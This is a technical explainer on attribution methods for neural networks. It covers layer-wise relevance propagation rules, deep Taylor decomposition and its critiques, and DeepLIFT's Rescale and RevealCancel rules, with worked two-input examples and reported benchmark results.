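The two-input example, f = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) at x = (2, 1), shows the cancellation. The hidden neurons have values 2 and 1 and contribute 2 and −1 to the output of 1, so their relevances are 2 and −1. All of the first neuron's relevance goes to x1. The second neuron receives 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, so the rule splits its relevance of −1 into −2 for x1 and 1 for x2. The total relevance is 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, the same as gradient × input.

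With ε = 0.1, the output passes 2/1.1 ≈ 1.82 to the first hidden neuron and −1/1.1 ≈ −0.91 to the second. The first passes about 1.73 to x1, and the second passes about −1.65 to x1 and 0.83 to x2. The scores of x1 and x2 are therefore about 0.08 and 0.83, and their sum is nearly a tenth less than the output. The two amounts for x1 no longer cancel because ε shrinks what the second hidden neuron passes on by a larger factor, as that neuron has the smaller sum. At ε = 2 the two inputs have equal scores, and any larger ε reverses their ranking, putting x1 above x2.

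### What the equivalence means for the method

Bach and colleagues presented their method as different from partial derivatives and more general, since it doesn't require differentiable neurons. In ReLU networks with winner-take-all pooling, however, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input and differs only in how it calculates them. The scores therefore have all the weaknesses of gradient × input, including zeros at saturation, jumps at a ReLU's threshold and noise in deep networks. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) describes the basic rule's explanations as typically noisy. Calculating the scores as gradient × input is also safer because, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, it gives the exact result that the ε rule approaches as ε shrinks to zero, without any division.

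This doesn't mean the scores are wrong. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) argues that a feature should count as relevant only if the classifier reacts to it and it is present in the input, and the product of derivative and input reflects both conditions. Kindermans and colleagues add that a ReLU network behaves like a linear function around any particular input, and that the basic rule correctly decomposes this function.

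The equivalence changes how to read Bach and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, which used the basic rule without ε. In one experiment, the blank area at the top of a "4" received strong positive relevance for the class "4", because a stroke there would have turned the digit into a "9". This was possible because they had scaled white pixels to −1 and black pixels to 1. If white had been 0, every white pixel would have had a score of zero. Kindermans and colleagues used digits with a zero background. Their heatmaps were crisp, partly because multiplying by zero erased the background, and they deteriorated as the researchers added noise to the images.

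In another experiment, Bach and colleagues flipped pixels between black and white. The network's score for the correct digit fell quickly when they started with the pixels with the highest relevance scores, and much more slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance scores were near zero. Flipping the background pixels with the highest relevance scores in a "3" turned it into an "8". These results are good evidence that the relevance scores identify pixels the network depends on, but they are equally good evidence for gradient × input because the network consisted of fully connected layers with ReLUs.

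The claim of generality is better supported for activation functions other than ReLU. Ancona and colleagues showed that the ε rule with a negligible ε is equivalent to backpropagating with the ratio g(z)/z in place of the derivative g'(z), then multiplying by the input. For a ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, which stays above zero even where the curve is nearly flat.

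Replacing the derivative of g with the ratio g(z)/z works badly when g(0) is not zero. The sigmoid function, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, equals about 0.50 at z = 0.01, so its ratio there is about 50, while its derivative is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε rule failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), and they suspected that these huge ratios were concentrating the relevance on a few features.

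### R-LRP and the problem of small denominators

The most recent attempt to repair the basic rule removes the division altogether. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, blame the rule's poor heatmaps on denominators close to zero, which can inflate the scores of unimportant pixels. Their method, R-LRP, multiplies where the basic rule divides:

R_i←j = (1 / M_j) × z_ij × R_j

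where M_j is the number of inputs to neuron j. (Convolutional layers have another scaling factor, which equals 1 in fully connected layers.) The formula has no ε or other parameter to tune. Residual networks still need a division, because R-LRP rescales the relevance of each branch before adding the branches together.

Nyiri and Gibaru tested the rules by keeping only the highest-scored inputs of each image, setting the rest to zero and measuring how often the network still gave the right answer. For a network that tells cats from dogs, keeping 15% of the inputs gave 81% accuracy with R-LRP and 62% with the best of the other rules. R-LRP also outperformed the other rules on 2,000 images from 1,000 classes with VGG-16, VGG-19 and the residual network ResNet-50. On ResNet-50, the ε rule produced numbers too large for the computer to represent unless ε was greater than 1.

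This diagnosis is questionable, however. According to the equivalence proof, a ReLU neuron with a small sum z_j also has a proportionally small relevance, so the two cancel. This fails if the denominator leaves out the bias, as it does in Nyiri and Gibaru's version of the basic rule. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 5 and −4.99 and a bias of 1, so that its activation is 1.01, and its relevance is also 1.01. With the bias in the denominator, the inputs get 5 and −4.99. Without it, the denominator is 0.01 and they get about 505 and −504. Their version of the ε rule also adds ε to negative sums, which can bring a denominator closer to zero. These choices may explain at least some of the instability. Restoring the bias would be a simpler repair, though it would still leave the noise of gradient × input.

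R-LRP also violates conservation more than its description suggests. Nyiri and Gibaru say that the scores sum to the output up to a factor, but the factor changes from one input to the next. In the two-input example, with both layers written as fully connected, the scores at (2, 1) are (0.5, 0.25), which sum to 0.75 for an output of 1. Doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles the output to 2 but multiplies the scores by eight, to (4, 2), which sum to 6.

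The first input gets twice the score of the second, x2, although x2 is smaller and determines the output. The ε rule approaches the same two-to-one ratio as ε grows, since a very large ε makes all the denominators nearly equal. Binder and colleagues found that ε = 100 did worse than ε = 1, which seems to conflict with R-LRP's good results. However, the two tests are hard to compare because Binder and colleagues used different networks and removed the top-scored pixels instead of keeping them. Nyiri and Gibaru also compared R-LRP with individual rules, although they note that users normally combine several rules to get the best heatmaps.

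## Rules that favour positive contributions and the Taylor argument for them

When a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the basic rule passes large positive and negative shares of its relevance to its inputs. Over many layers, this leaves large scores of opposite sign side by side at the pixels, which causes much of the noise in the basic rule's heatmaps. The αβ, z+ and γ rules limit the size of these shares by giving positive contributions more weight than negative ones.

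### Three ways to favour positive contributions

Bach and colleagues designed the αβ rule as an alternative to the ε rule. Let z_ij⁺ = max(0, z_ij) be the positive part of a contribution and z_ij⁻ = min(0, z_ij) its negative part. The rule is

R_i = Σ_j ( α z_ij⁺ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁺ − β z_ij⁻ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁻ ) R_j,  with α − β = 1

The inputs that contribute positively to neuron j share α times its relevance R_j, and those that contribute negatively share −β times R_j. These shares add up to R_j because α − β = 1. A bias counts towards the denominator for contributions of the same sign.

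Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij⁺ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁺ ) R_j

Every score then has the same sign as the output. Excitation backpropagation, a method for locating objects in photographs, uses the same rule and treats the shares as probabilities in a random walk. The walk starts at the output and steps down from neuron j to neuron i with probability z_ij⁺ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁺. A neuron's score is the probability that the walk passes through it.

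The γ rule is more recent. Montavon and several co-authors proposed it in a 2019 overview of layer-wise relevance propagation. It keeps the negative contributions but multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ. For activations a_i that are zero or positive,

R_i = Σ_j [ a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_i' a_i' (w_i'j + γ w_i'j⁺) ] R_j

With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the z+ rule. For a neuron with contributions of 10 and −9, each unit of relevance splits as follows:

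| Rule | Input contributing 10 | Input contributing −9 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | −9 |
| γ = 0.25 | 3.57 | −2.57 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 |
| z+ | 1 | 0 |

The αβ rule would give the same split for contributions of 10 and −1, since it fixes the two totals in advance. Under the γ rule, the totals still depend on how nearly the contributions cancel, but only up to a limit, which the basic rule lacks. In an active neuron without a bias, the negative total stays below 1/γ times the neuron's relevance in magnitude, or 4 times for γ = 0.25.

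### The two-input example

In the network f = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) at x = (2, 1), the hidden neurons contribute 2 and −1 to the output of 1. The z+ rule sends all the relevance to the first hidden neuron, which passes it to x1, so the scores are (1, 0). The rule assigns the whole output to x1 for all positive inputs. Guided backpropagation gave the same scores at (2, 1) for much the same reason, since neither method gives x2 credit for weakening a neuron that lowers the output. In the saturation example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), only the constant 1 raises the output, so the z+ rule assigns all the relevance to this constant and none to the inputs.

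With α = 2 and β = 1, the hidden neurons get relevances of 2 and −1. The second hidden neuron has a positive contribution from x1 and a negative one from x2, so it passes 2 × (−1) = −2 to x1 and −1 × (−1) = 1 to x2. The first hidden neuron is a problem because x1 is its only input. Applied literally, the rule doubles this neuron's relevance of 2 and sends 4 to x1. The scores are then (2, 1), which sum to 3 rather than the output of 1.

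In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) point out that the αβ rule conserves relevance only if every neuron has contributions of both signs, an assumption that earlier papers left implicit. In their repaired version, a neuron whose contributions all have the same sign distributes exactly its own relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The first hidden neuron then sends a relevance of 2 to x1, and the scores are (0, 1), the same as gradient × input.

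In this example, the repaired rule gives the hidden neurons 1 + β and −β, so x1 gets (1 + β) − β(1 + β) = 1 − β² and x2 gets β². The input scores therefore depend only on β. They are (0.75, 0.25) with β = 0.5, and they match the Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5) with β ≈ 0.71.

The γ rule takes four steps:

1. At the output, the contributions 2 and −1 become 2(1 + γ) and −1, which sum to 1 + 2γ. The first hidden neuron gets 2(1 + γ)/(1 + 2γ) and the second gets −1/(1 + 2γ).
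2. The first hidden neuron passes everything to x1.
3. The second hidden neuron also has contributions of 2 and −1, so it divides its relevance in the same proportions. It passes −2(1 + γ)/(1 + 2γ)² to x1 and 1/(1 + 2γ)² to x2.
4. The total for x1 is 2(1 + γ)/(1 + 2γ) × [1 − 1/(1 + 2γ)] = 4γ(1 + γ)/(1 + 2γ)².

The two scores add up to 1, because 4γ(1 + γ) + 1 = (1 + 2γ)². They are (0, 1) at γ = 0, about (0.56, 0.44) at γ = 0.25 and about (0.89, 0.11) at γ = 1. Raising γ gradually moves all the credit from x2 to x1.

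The scores are equal at γ ≈ 0.21, but this value depends on the input. For x = (10, 1), the output is still 1 and the Shapley values are still (0.5, 0.5), yet γ = 0.25 gives scores of about (0.78, 0.22). No fixed γ matches the Shapley values at both points.

The rules also behave differently where a ReLU switches on. With x2 held at 1, the second hidden neuron switches on when x1 rises past 1. Below that threshold, x1 gets all the credit under every rule. Above it, the scores from gradient × input and the repaired αβ rule with α = 2 jump to (0, 1), while the z+ scores don't change and the γ scores change smoothly. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that z+ scores are always continuous at a ReLU's threshold. With fixed weights, the repaired αβ rule's scores can jump there only if the neuron that switches on makes the first positive or first negative contribution to a neuron above it, as it does here.

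### Whether the maps become less noisy

The gain in stability is large on a real network. Gibaru and Nyiri applied the rules to VGG-16, using the repaired version of the αβ rule. In maps for 200 photographs, half of the basic rule's relevance at the pixels was negative, with signs alternating from pixel to pixel. The negative part was 20% for the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, and zero for the z+ rule. The basic rule also left 92% of the output to the network's biases, compared with 32% for the αβ rule and 16% for the z+ rule. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs, the basic rule's maps typically changed by 1.5% and the others by less than 0.1%.

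They also ran an occlusion test in which they blurred patches of 16 × 16 pixels, once starting with the highest-scored patches and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A random map scored about zero and the basic rule 0.05, while the z+ rule and the αβ rule both scored 0.43. The basic rule scored low partly because its positive and negative scores cancel within a patch.

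The two better rules were more stable, but they ranked the pixels almost identically for the network's top two classes. This fits the finding of Sixt and colleagues that most modified backward passes, including excitation backpropagation, ignore the parameters of later layers.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The αβ rule originally had no argument for any particular values of α and β, so people chose them by looking at the relevance maps. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to derive the rule from the network's function instead.

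They began with an ordinary first-order Taylor expansion. Choose a root point x̃, where f(x̃) = 0, and expand f around it:

f(x) ≈ Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i (at x̃) × (x_i − x̃_i)

Each term in the sum is the score of one input. A good root point lacks the object the network detected but otherwise stays close to the image. For a photograph of a building, it might be the same photograph with the building blurred out. But finding the nearest root of a deep network requires a slow search that may fail. In a test on handwritten digits, expanding the whole network around a nearby root also lost much of the relevance, because the terms the approximation omits were large.

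Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this difficult expansion with an easy one for each neuron. A neuron's relevance is a function of the activations in the layer below, and the method expands that function around a root point chosen for that neuron.

Montavon and colleagues wanted the scores to satisfy conservation and never be negative. The second requirement assumes that nothing in the image counts as evidence against the object. That assumption may be reasonable for a detector whose output runs from "absent" to "present", but the requirement excludes the basic rule from the start.

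### Deriving the z+ rule

Take a neuron j with activation a_j = max(0, Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j), where the inputs a_i are zero or positive and the bias b_j is zero or negative. Assume its relevance is its activation times a positive constant, R_j = c_j a_j.

1. If a_j = 0, the neuron has no relevance to pass on. Otherwise it is active, and R_j = c_j (Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j) is a linear function whose slope with respect to a_i is c_j w_ij.
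2. To find a root point, start at the actual activations and move along a straight line, ã_i = a_i − t v_i, where the numbers v_i set the direction. The relevance reaches zero when Σ_i (a_i − t v_i) w_ij + b_j = 0, which means t = a_j / Σ_i v_i w_ij.
3. The Taylor term for input i is the slope times the distance moved, c_j w_ij × t v_i. Since c_j a_j = R_j, this equals R_i←j = (v_i w_ij / Σ_i' v_i' w_i'j) R_j. The constant c_j has dropped out.
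4. Choose a direction that lowers only the inputs with positive weights, in proportion to their size: v_i = a_i if w_ij > 0, and v_i = 0 otherwise. At t = 1 these inputs have all reached zero and the others haven't changed. What remains of the neuron's sum is negative contributions and a bias that isn't positive, so the sum has fallen to zero or below. The root point therefore lies at or before t = 1, and no activation has become negative on the way.
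5. Put this direction into the formula from step 3. Then v_i w_ij = a_i w_ij⁺ = z_ij⁺, so R_i←j = (z_ij⁺ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁺) R_j. Adding up the shares from all neurons j gives the z+ rule.

The expansion is exact for this idealised neuron. Montavon and colleagues noted in 2017 that the relevance is piecewise linear, so there are no higher-order terms.

### Other root points and the first layer

Pixel values can be negative after the usual rescaling, so step 4 doesn't work for the first layer. Montavon and colleagues derived two other rules for that layer from the formula in step 3.

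The w² rule applies when inputs can take any value. It moves along the neuron's weights, v_i = w_ij, which leads to the nearest root point:

R_i = Σ_j ( w_ij² / Σ_i' w_i'j² ) R_j

The z^B rule applies when every input lies between a lowest value l_i ≤ 0 and a highest value h_i ≥ 0, as pixels do. It moves inputs with positive weights towards their lowest value and inputs with negative weights towards their highest:

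R_i = Σ_j [ (z_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_i' (z_i'j − l_i' w_i'j⁺ − h_i' w_i'j⁻) ] R_j

where w_ij⁻ = min(0, w_ij). The numerator is never negative, so neither are the shares.

The second hidden neuron of the two-input example, ReLU(x1 − x2), shows how much depends on the direction. Its value at (2, 1) is 1, and its roots lie on the line x1 = x2. If its relevance is also 1, the rules give:

| Rule | Direction | Root point | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
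|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| γ = 0.25 | (2.5, 1) | (0.33, 0.33) | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| z+ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| w² | (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z^B, inputs from 0 to 4 | (2, −3) | (1.6, 1.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

All five rows conserve relevance, and all five root points are legitimate inputs. Montavon and colleagues themselves derive the basic rule this way, using the direction v_i = a_i. The Taylor argument therefore leads to the z+ rule only if scores are also required to be positive. In the complete two-input network, the choice of rule for the first layer makes no difference. The z+ rule at the output gives this neuron no relevance, so x1 receives all the relevance under the w² and z^B rules too.

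The choice of rule does matter on images. Montavon and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a pair of handwritten digits included a digit from 0 to 3. The w² rule, which ignores pixel values when dividing a neuron's relevance, produced blurred maps that aligned poorly with the digits. The z^B rule's maps were also blurred, but they covered the whole digit and aligned with it.

### From one layer to many

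The assumption R_j = c_j a_j holds exactly in a network with one hidden layer whose activations are simply added up, with c_j = 1. For deeper networks, Montavon and colleagues suppose that the layer above has already used the z+ rule. The relevance of neuron j is then

R_j = a_j × Σ_k w_jk⁺ R_k / Σ_j' a_j' w_j'k⁺

The factor after a_j corresponds to c_j. It depends on the activations through both the relevances R_k and the denominators, but Montavon and colleagues argue that this dependence is weak and treat the factor as constant. They can then repeat the derivation layer by layer down to the pixels.

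"Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition" compared this shortcut with training a separate model to predict the neurons' relevance, using a digit network with two hidden layers. The two methods produced heatmaps of similar quality. The paper then explained two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, using the z^B rule at the first layer and the z+ rule above it. In the photographs shown, the heatmaps covered the whole object and looked alike for both networks.

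With hand-picked parameters α = 2 and β = 1, the αβ rule worked well for CaffeNet, but its maps were too sparse for GoogleNet and contained a lot of negative relevance for digits. Deep Taylor decomposition gave similar maps in all three cases without tuning. However, the older rules produced sharper maps and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, and Montavon and colleagues could not explain why.

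### Root points in the wrong region

The assumption that c_j is constant fails in the two-input example. At (2, 1), the first hidden neuron has an activation of 2 and receives a relevance of 1 from the z+ rule, so deep Taylor decomposition treats its relevance as 0.5 × x1 and credits x1. But this relevance is the whole output, which equals x2 as long as x1 is greater than x2. As x1 rises, c_j falls and exactly offsets the increase. Expanding the neuron's actual relevance would give all the credit to x2.

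Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, traced the problem to the choice of root points. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and within each region the gradient is constant and a first-order expansion is exact. If the root point lies in a different region from the input, its gradient may be largely unrelated to the gradient at the input, and the error is unbounded.

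These regions can be tiny, since their number can grow exponentially with depth. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't avoid this difficulty. Although a single neuron computes a simple function, a root point for one layer's relevance must still lie in a region where all the layers above behave linearly. In the two-input example, the root point for the first hidden neuron is (0, 1). On the way there from (2, 1), x1 falls below x2, the second hidden neuron switches off, and the gradient of the output changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

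They then ask what happens if the root points do stay in the right region. Suppose first that they don't move when the input changes slightly. The scores are then

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If the root point is zero and has no relevance of its own, this is gradient × input. Deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to be more stable than the gradient, so this outcome defeats its purpose.

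If the root points can change with the input, the theory allows too many different explanations. In the two-input example, call the hidden activations h1 and h2. Any point (r, r) is a root of the output h1 − h2, and expanding around it gives the first hidden neuron a relevance of h1 − r. The next expansion needs the derivative of this relevance with respect to x1, which is 1 − ∂r/∂x1. If r is constant, the derivative is 1. The z+ rule uses r = h2, which rises as fast as x1, so the derivative is 0. The theory does not specify how r should change with the input, so the derivative can take any value. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation.

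To see how often root points miss the region, they built a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases. They calculated root points for 1,000 random inputs and compared the gradients at each input and its root point. Equal gradients are necessary for the two to share a region, but not sufficient. For the γ rule with γ = 1, the gradients agreed in only 38.7% of cases, so at least 61% of the root points lay outside the input's region. About 14% of the root points gave the same output as the original input, so they can't account for that output. None of the tested rules reached the required 100% gradient agreement.

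The network was small and untrained, which is enough to refute a general claim but doesn't show how far off the scores are in a trained classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more regions. They also considered replacing the ReLU with a smooth function, which would allow root points anywhere, but a network with n layers would then need derivatives of order n.

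Wojciech Samek, who helped develop the method, had already answered a related criticism. With Leila Arras and Ahmed Osman, he found that the z+ rule picked out the right objects in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. They suggested that the rule's known insensitivity to later layers might matter mainly in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment and found that the maps did highlight the right object, but looked the same when the researchers used the rule to explain a wrong answer. Neither result addresses the objections to the rule's derivation.

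The z+ rule is still useful despite those objections, because it conserves relevance and its maps are stable. But the objections remove an influential reason for trusting its scores. Reviews of the field had cited the theory as grounds for calling layer-wise relevance propagation trustworthy. The theory also lacks axioms like those that single out the Shapley value. The 2019 overview that introduced the γ rule offers practical advice rather than a derivation. It advises users to inspect the network's layers and to ask people which kind of explanation they understand best.

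### Relevance as a flow close to a reference

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri proposed a foundation based on optimal transport that uses no root points or constant factors. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving mass from one distribution to another while minimising an objective function. The entropic version adds to this function a penalty for departing from a reference.

They treat relevance as a flow from the output down to the inputs that satisfies conservation at every hidden neuron. Many flows do. The forward pass supplies a reference ρ_ij for every connection, and dividing it by the neuron's total gives the proportions K_ij = ρ_ij / Σ_i' ρ_i'j. For positive references, the distance between the flow's proportions p and the reference proportions q at a neuron is the relative entropy

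KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

which is zero only if p and q are equal. The total distance adds these up over all neurons, weighted by the relevance passing through each. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that exactly one conserving flow minimises the total, that its distance is zero, and that it is given by

R_i←j = K_ij R_j

Setting ρ_ij = z_ij gives the basic rule, and setting ρ_ij = z_ij⁺ gives the z+ rule. Weighting the positive and negative parts by α and β gives the αβ rule. The γ rule, which they don't discuss, fits the same scheme with ρ_ij = (1 + γ) z_ij⁺ + z_ij⁻.

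This is a weaker justification than it seems. Because the minimum is zero, the best flow copies the reference proportions, so choosing a reference is the same as choosing a rule. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem doesn't pick out a reference or guarantee that the scores are faithful to the network. The theorem avoids the errors of the Taylor argument, but it gives no reason to favour positive contributions. For references with negative entries, they also have to add a condition on the signs, and the flow no longer describes probabilities. For the z+ rule, the flow does describe probabilities, and its paths are those of the random walk in excitation backpropagation.

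The framework is more useful for repairing and extending the rules. Treating conservation as a strict constraint exposed the fault in the αβ rule and also shows where the z+ rule fails. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network whose hidden values can be negative, some neurons have only negative contributions, so the z+ rule has no positive contributions through which to pass their relevance back. The rule typically lost 45% of the output in this network, while the repaired version lost none.

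The same experiment weakens the case for favouring positive contributions. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the repaired z+ rule and the basic rule both scored 0.216 in the occlusion test, so the z+ rule no longer had the large advantage it had on VGG-16. With α = 2 and β = 1, the absolute values of the scores typically added up to 21 times the output.

The best result on ConvNeXt-Tiny, 0.249, came from a new variant that weights positive and negative contributions differently for each neuron. The more active a neuron is compared with the rest of its layer, the more of its relevance goes to the inputs that raise it, and the rest goes to the inputs that lower it. On VGG-16, where activations are never negative, an input that lowers a neuron therefore receives positive relevance whenever the neuron's own relevance is positive. Bach and colleagues had rejected distributing relevance according to the absolute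 size of contributions because it has the same fault. An occlusion test that rewards maps for covering the object may not detect this fault.

When all shares are positive, the flow can also show which hidden channels carry the relevance of a chosen part of the image. Gibaru and Nyiri did this for 200 photographs of cats and dogs with VGG-16 and the z+ rule. The head typically received 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body, and half of the head's relevance passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. These figures describe the flow under the z+ rule, but showing that the network depends on those channels would require changing them and observing the output.

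Another rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, compares the amounts on each connection with the reference rather than the proportions at each neuron. On VGG-16 it scored 0.33 in the occlusion test, against 0.43 for the z+ rule, and took 22 seconds per image instead of 0.16. It also depends on details that don't affect the network's output. Multiplying a hidden neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weights by 9 leaves the function unchanged, but in a small example with an output of 5, this raised the relevance passing through that neuron from 3.3 to 4.3. Under the z+ rule, it was 4 both times.

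## DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP, which measure contributions from a reference input

Deep Taylor decomposition compares each neuron with its own root point, which need not correspond to any actual input. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important Features) uses a single reference input for the whole network. Running this input through the network gives every neuron a reference activation. DeepLIFT then explains the difference between the network's output and its output at the reference.

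### Differences and multipliers

Let t be the activation of a neuron, t⁰ its reference activation, and Δt = t − t⁰ the difference between them. If the neurons x_1, …, x_n determine t, each of them gets a contribution C_i, and the contributions must add up to the difference:

Σ_i C_i = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this condition summation-to-delta. It is conservation applied to differences.

To pass contributions through several layers, they divide each one by the difference that produced it. The result is a multiplier, m(x_i, t) = C_i / Δx_i, which resembles a derivative but describes a finite change instead of a tiny one. Multipliers also follow a chain rule. If hidden neurons y_j lie between the inputs and t, then

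m(x_i, t) = Σ_j m(x_i, y_j) × m(y_j, t)

The input contributions still add up to Δt. Because the contributions to each y_j add up to Δy_j, multiplying both sides by Δx_i and summing over the inputs gives Σ_j Δy_j × m(y_j, t), which equals Δt. DeepLIFT needs one forward pass for the input, one for the reference and one backward pass.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers dense and convolutional layers. For y = b + Σ_i w_i x_i, it sets

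C_i = w_i Δx_i

so the multiplier is simply the weight, and the backward step for a convolution is the usual transposed convolution. The bias is the same for the input and the reference, so it cancels out and never receives a share.

The Rescale rule covers activation functions. An activation y = g(z) has only one input, so that input must receive the whole difference:

m(z, y) = Δy / Δz = (g(z) − g(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

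This ratio is the slope of the line between the reference and the actual value. When z is very close to z⁰, the derivative of g replaces the ratio to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

The rule handles saturation because the line can have a slope where the curve is flat. Take the earlier example y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2) at (1, 1), with a reference of (0, 0):

1. The sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1. Each input contributes −1 to this change.
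2. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is −1 / −2 = 0.5.
3. The ReLU's output enters y with a weight of −1, so each input scores −1 × 0.5 × −1 = 0.5.

The gradient is zero here, but Rescale gives (0.5, 0.5), the same as the Shapley values.

DeepLIFT also removes the jump in attribution at a ReLU's threshold. In the earlier example y = ReLU(x − 10), with a reference of zero, the multiplier at x = 10 + ε is ε / (10 + ε). The score of x is therefore ε, whereas gradient × input gives 10 + ε.

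Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) proved in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that Rescale gives the same scores as integrated gradients within a single layer. As the layer's inputs move along a straight line from the reference, z changes at a constant rate, so the average slope of g along the way is Δy / Δz. The two methods can differ in a deep network because hidden activations don't always move in a straight line when the input does.

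Rescale improves on the basic relevance rule only if some neurons have non-zero reference activations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes layer-wise relevance propagation as DeepLIFT with every reference activation fixed at zero. In a ReLU network without biases, an all-zero reference input makes every reference activation zero, so Rescale reduces to gradient × input. The two-input example, f = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), is such a network. At (2, 1), both ReLUs have a multiplier of 1, so x1 gets 2 − 2 = 0 and x2 gets 1.

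### The RevealCancel rule

The score of 0 for x1 does not reflect a dependence between the inputs. In the second hidden neuron, x2 cancels part of x1's contribution, which it could not do if x1 were zero. Rescale does not capture this dependence because it applies the same multiplier to both inputs.

The RevealCancel rule, also from Shrikumar and colleagues, separates the positive contributions to z, whose sum is Δz⁺, from the negative ones, whose sum is Δz⁻. It considers both orders in which the two groups can be added to the reference and averages their effects:

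Δy⁺ = ½ [g(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − g(z⁰)] + ½ [g(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − g(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [g(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − g(z⁰)] + ½ [g(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − g(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive group and the negative group. The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δz⁺ and Δy⁻/Δz⁻, so each input receives a share of its group's effect in proportion to its contribution.

In the second hidden neuron of the two-input example, x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes −1. If x1 is added first, the neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2, then falls to 1 when x2 is added. If x2 is added first, the activation stays at 0, then rises to 1 when x1 is added. Averaged over both orders, the effects are +1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. This neuron enters the output with a weight of −1, so x1 gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and x2 gets 0.5, which are the Shapley values.

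The match holds for any non-negative inputs, where RevealCancel assigns half of the smaller value to each input. At (10, 1), it gives (0.5, 0.5), whereas the γ rule with γ = 0.25 gave about (0.78, 0.22).

RevealCancel can miss the Shapley values when several inputs change the output in the same direction. For y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (2, 1), both contributions are positive, so RevealCancel splits the output of 2 in proportion to the inputs, giving about 1.33 and 0.67. The Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because only x1 exceeds the threshold of 1 on its own. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes Rescale as treating a neuron's inputs as one group and RevealCancel as treating them as two. Finer groupings are possible, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

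### Changing digits and finding DNA patterns

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. Then they erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), starting with the largest positive differences, and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target.

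Across 1,000 images, RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other backward-pass methods. Replacing it with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Guided backpropagation did poorly, which fits the earlier finding that its pictures hardly depend on the class.

The test erased pixels by setting them to zero, which was also DeepLIFT's reference value. Such a match can affect how methods compare. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, gradient × input and integrated gradients are among the optimal methods when a deletion test replaces pixels with zeros, but that different methods are optimal when it uses uniform noise. The match can't explain RevealCancel's lead over those two methods, since both also used a zero reference. But the lead might not hold if pixels were erased another way.

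The second experiment used simulated DNA, so the correct answer was known. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of each of two motifs, short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. Equal numbers of sequences contained both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1, and neither. A network with two convolutional layers, average pooling and one dense layer learned to detect GATA1, TAL1, and the presence of both.

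For each sequence, the researchers took the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores of their letters. A TAL1 motif should score high for the TAL1 output and low for the GATA1 output. For the "both" output, it should score higher if the sequence also contains a GATA1 motif.

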